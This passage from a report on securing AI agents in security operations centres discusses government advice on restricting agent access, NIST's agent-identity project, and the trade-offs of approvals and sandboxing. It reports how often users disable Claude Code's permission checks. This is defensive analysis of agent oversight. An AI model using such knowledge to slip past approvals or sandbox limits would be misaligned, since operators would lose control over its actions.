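Taken literally, this advice would rule out most AI-assisted threat hunting, because logins, emails and network records are sensitive. Masking names and limiting searches would reduce the risk, but the task would still be sensitive. The agencies also recommend increasing access gradually as an organisation gains experience. A SOC following their advice closely could start with an agent that drafts queries without seeing any results, and then let it search one kind of log.

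### NIST's work on agent identity

The agencies tell organisations to give each agent an identity, but there is no settled standard for doing so. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a NIST project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Their concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked for comments and set no requirements.

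NIST's project on identity standards for AI agents drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference announcement *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which describes the project as planned. Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards* reports that NIST intends the project to end with a practice guide based on systems built in its laboratories from commercial products. The guide would give organisations a working example to copy.

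NIST has begun a series of blog posts on the subject. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 27 October. In September, NIST (2026) finished guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. They cover the kind of secret that the LiteLLM attackers used and stole, though they are not specific to agents.

Organisations that choose their own method now may have to change it later, so it makes sense to keep agents' identities in the gateway or the company's login system instead of building them separately into every tool.

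### What strict limits cost defenders

Limits on agents can prevent useful work as well as damage. A threat-hunting agent restricted to non-sensitive records would miss most of the evidence it needs.

Approvals also interrupt people. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automatic check submit about 25% more code changes than those who do not. The comparison was not randomised, and more productive programmers may be more likely to adopt the feature. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the extra code.

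There is stronger evidence that people get around controls that interrupt them too often. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed almost any command. 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A SOC with a very strict gateway could have the same problem if analysts gave agents their own passwords.

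Sandboxing, a safer alternative to approval, isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as safe but hard to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability. A hunting agent often needs access that nobody planned for, so its sandbox would need frequent changes.

The most serious objection to requiring approval is that intruders can act while defenders wait for it. The six agencies partly address this by recommending that actions be classified by likelihood, impact and reversibility. A SOC could reasonably let an agent lock an ordinary clerk's account at once and have a person review it in the morning, but hold any request to lock an administrator's account for approval. Deleting logs cannot be undone and almost never helps to stop an intruder, so holding those requests hinders defenders very little.
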